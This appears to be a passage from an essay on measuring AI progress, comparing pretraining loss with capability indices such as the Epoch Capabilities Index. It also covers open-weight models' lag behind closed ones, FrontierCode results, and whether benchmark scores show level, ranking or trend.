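Benchmark scores show no such break. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that September. Scores rose about 15 points a year both before and after March, though they come from different editions of the index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's own capability index shows no break either. METR tentatively attributes the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability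 measures to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss does not capture.

More seriously, loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone tracking only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

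Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much loss leaves out. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted the equation

$$\text{ECI} = \alpha + \beta L + \gamma t$$

where *t* is the release date and γ is the yearly gain in the capability index among models with the same loss. The estimate of γ was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the improvement came from something other than better prediction of text. The share may be different for closed models.

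The 2026 break may also have a cause specific to OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In that case, the steep line after February is partly a recovery, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. Others suspect the measurement, because the test text was code and recent models train on more code, but Ivanov got similar results from web text and code. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test set is small and that developers tokenize text differently, which makes their losses hard to compare.

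Developers have had little reason to game their models' loss, because they did not publish it. But under Pachocki's proposal, a company facing a limit on loss would benefit from making its loss look worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be highly capable.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the measure. Using general scores from Artificial Analysis, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Some of the difference may come from the estimates' different dates, since a single new release can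 shorten the lag.

A lag in months is a gap in scores divided by the rate of progress. Ivanov cites a rate of 16.6 points a year for the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, three months is about 4 points and six and a half months is about 9. If contamination added 2 points to an open-weight model's general score, as in the kind of effect described earlier for the index, it would hide about a month and a half of lag. That could be part of the explanation, but the developers of open-weight models may also have put less work into cybersecurity.

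FrontierCode's results show how much a score can depend on the choice of questions and the way the score is calculated. Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model Lu and colleagues tested.

| Set of tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 51.8% | 37% | 15 | 1.4 |
| Hardest 100 | 34.3% | 16% | 18 | 2.1 |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 10 | 3.5 |

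The gap in points is smallest on the hardest tasks, but the ratio is largest there. A company with routine programming work would lose fairly little by using Kimi, while one with very hard problems would be using a model that scores less than a third as high as the alternative. A single figure for the lag in months doesn't show this difference.

### Level, ranking and trend

There is a strong case against treating scores as measures of a model's absolute level of performance. Maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes the tests, and the companies' own figures for real work are far below estimates from benchmarks. Some scores are instead too low, because the tests are faulty or the harness holds the model back, so a reader can't tell how far a given score is from real performance, or in which direction.

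*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, explains that if a benchmark score has any positive correlation with ability, the higher-scoring model is more likely to be the better one. A claim about the size of the difference in ability requires a nearly exact relationship between score and ability. Contamination also seems to do limited damage to rankings. Zhu reports that removing benchmarks flagged for contamination from an AI price index left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

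The sceptical case is stronger for models with similar scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the plausible range for GPT-5.2 Pro is 153.0 to 157.2, and for GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, it is 153.7 to 159.7. These ranges overlap too much to establish which model is better. The index can separate GPT-5.2 Pro from o3, which was released eight months earlier and has a range of 145.3 to 148.5. Even a clear lead on an overall index may not hold for a particular task, as GPT-5's code quality shows.

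There is very good evidence that models' general performance has improved, though the rate of improvement is less certain. Test scores, maintainers' acceptance rates for code and pretraining loss all improved, and models began to solve open mathematical problems. The main reason for doubt is that some of the gain comes from training on tasks like those in the tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older models the same task training, the newer models' advantage at equal computing power nearly vanished. But that comparison leaves out any gain from greater computing power, which newer models have usually had.

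The speed of progress is much less certain. In Zhu's example, removing the flagged benchmarks changed the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6, even though the ranking hardly moved. Time horizons are more reassuring. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount does not affect how fast they grow. An error that grows from year to year would affect it, however, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

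People who accept the scores can still disagree about what a change in the pace of progress means. METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI's help with research probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and suggests that Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, there is no reason to expect the pace to keep doubling.
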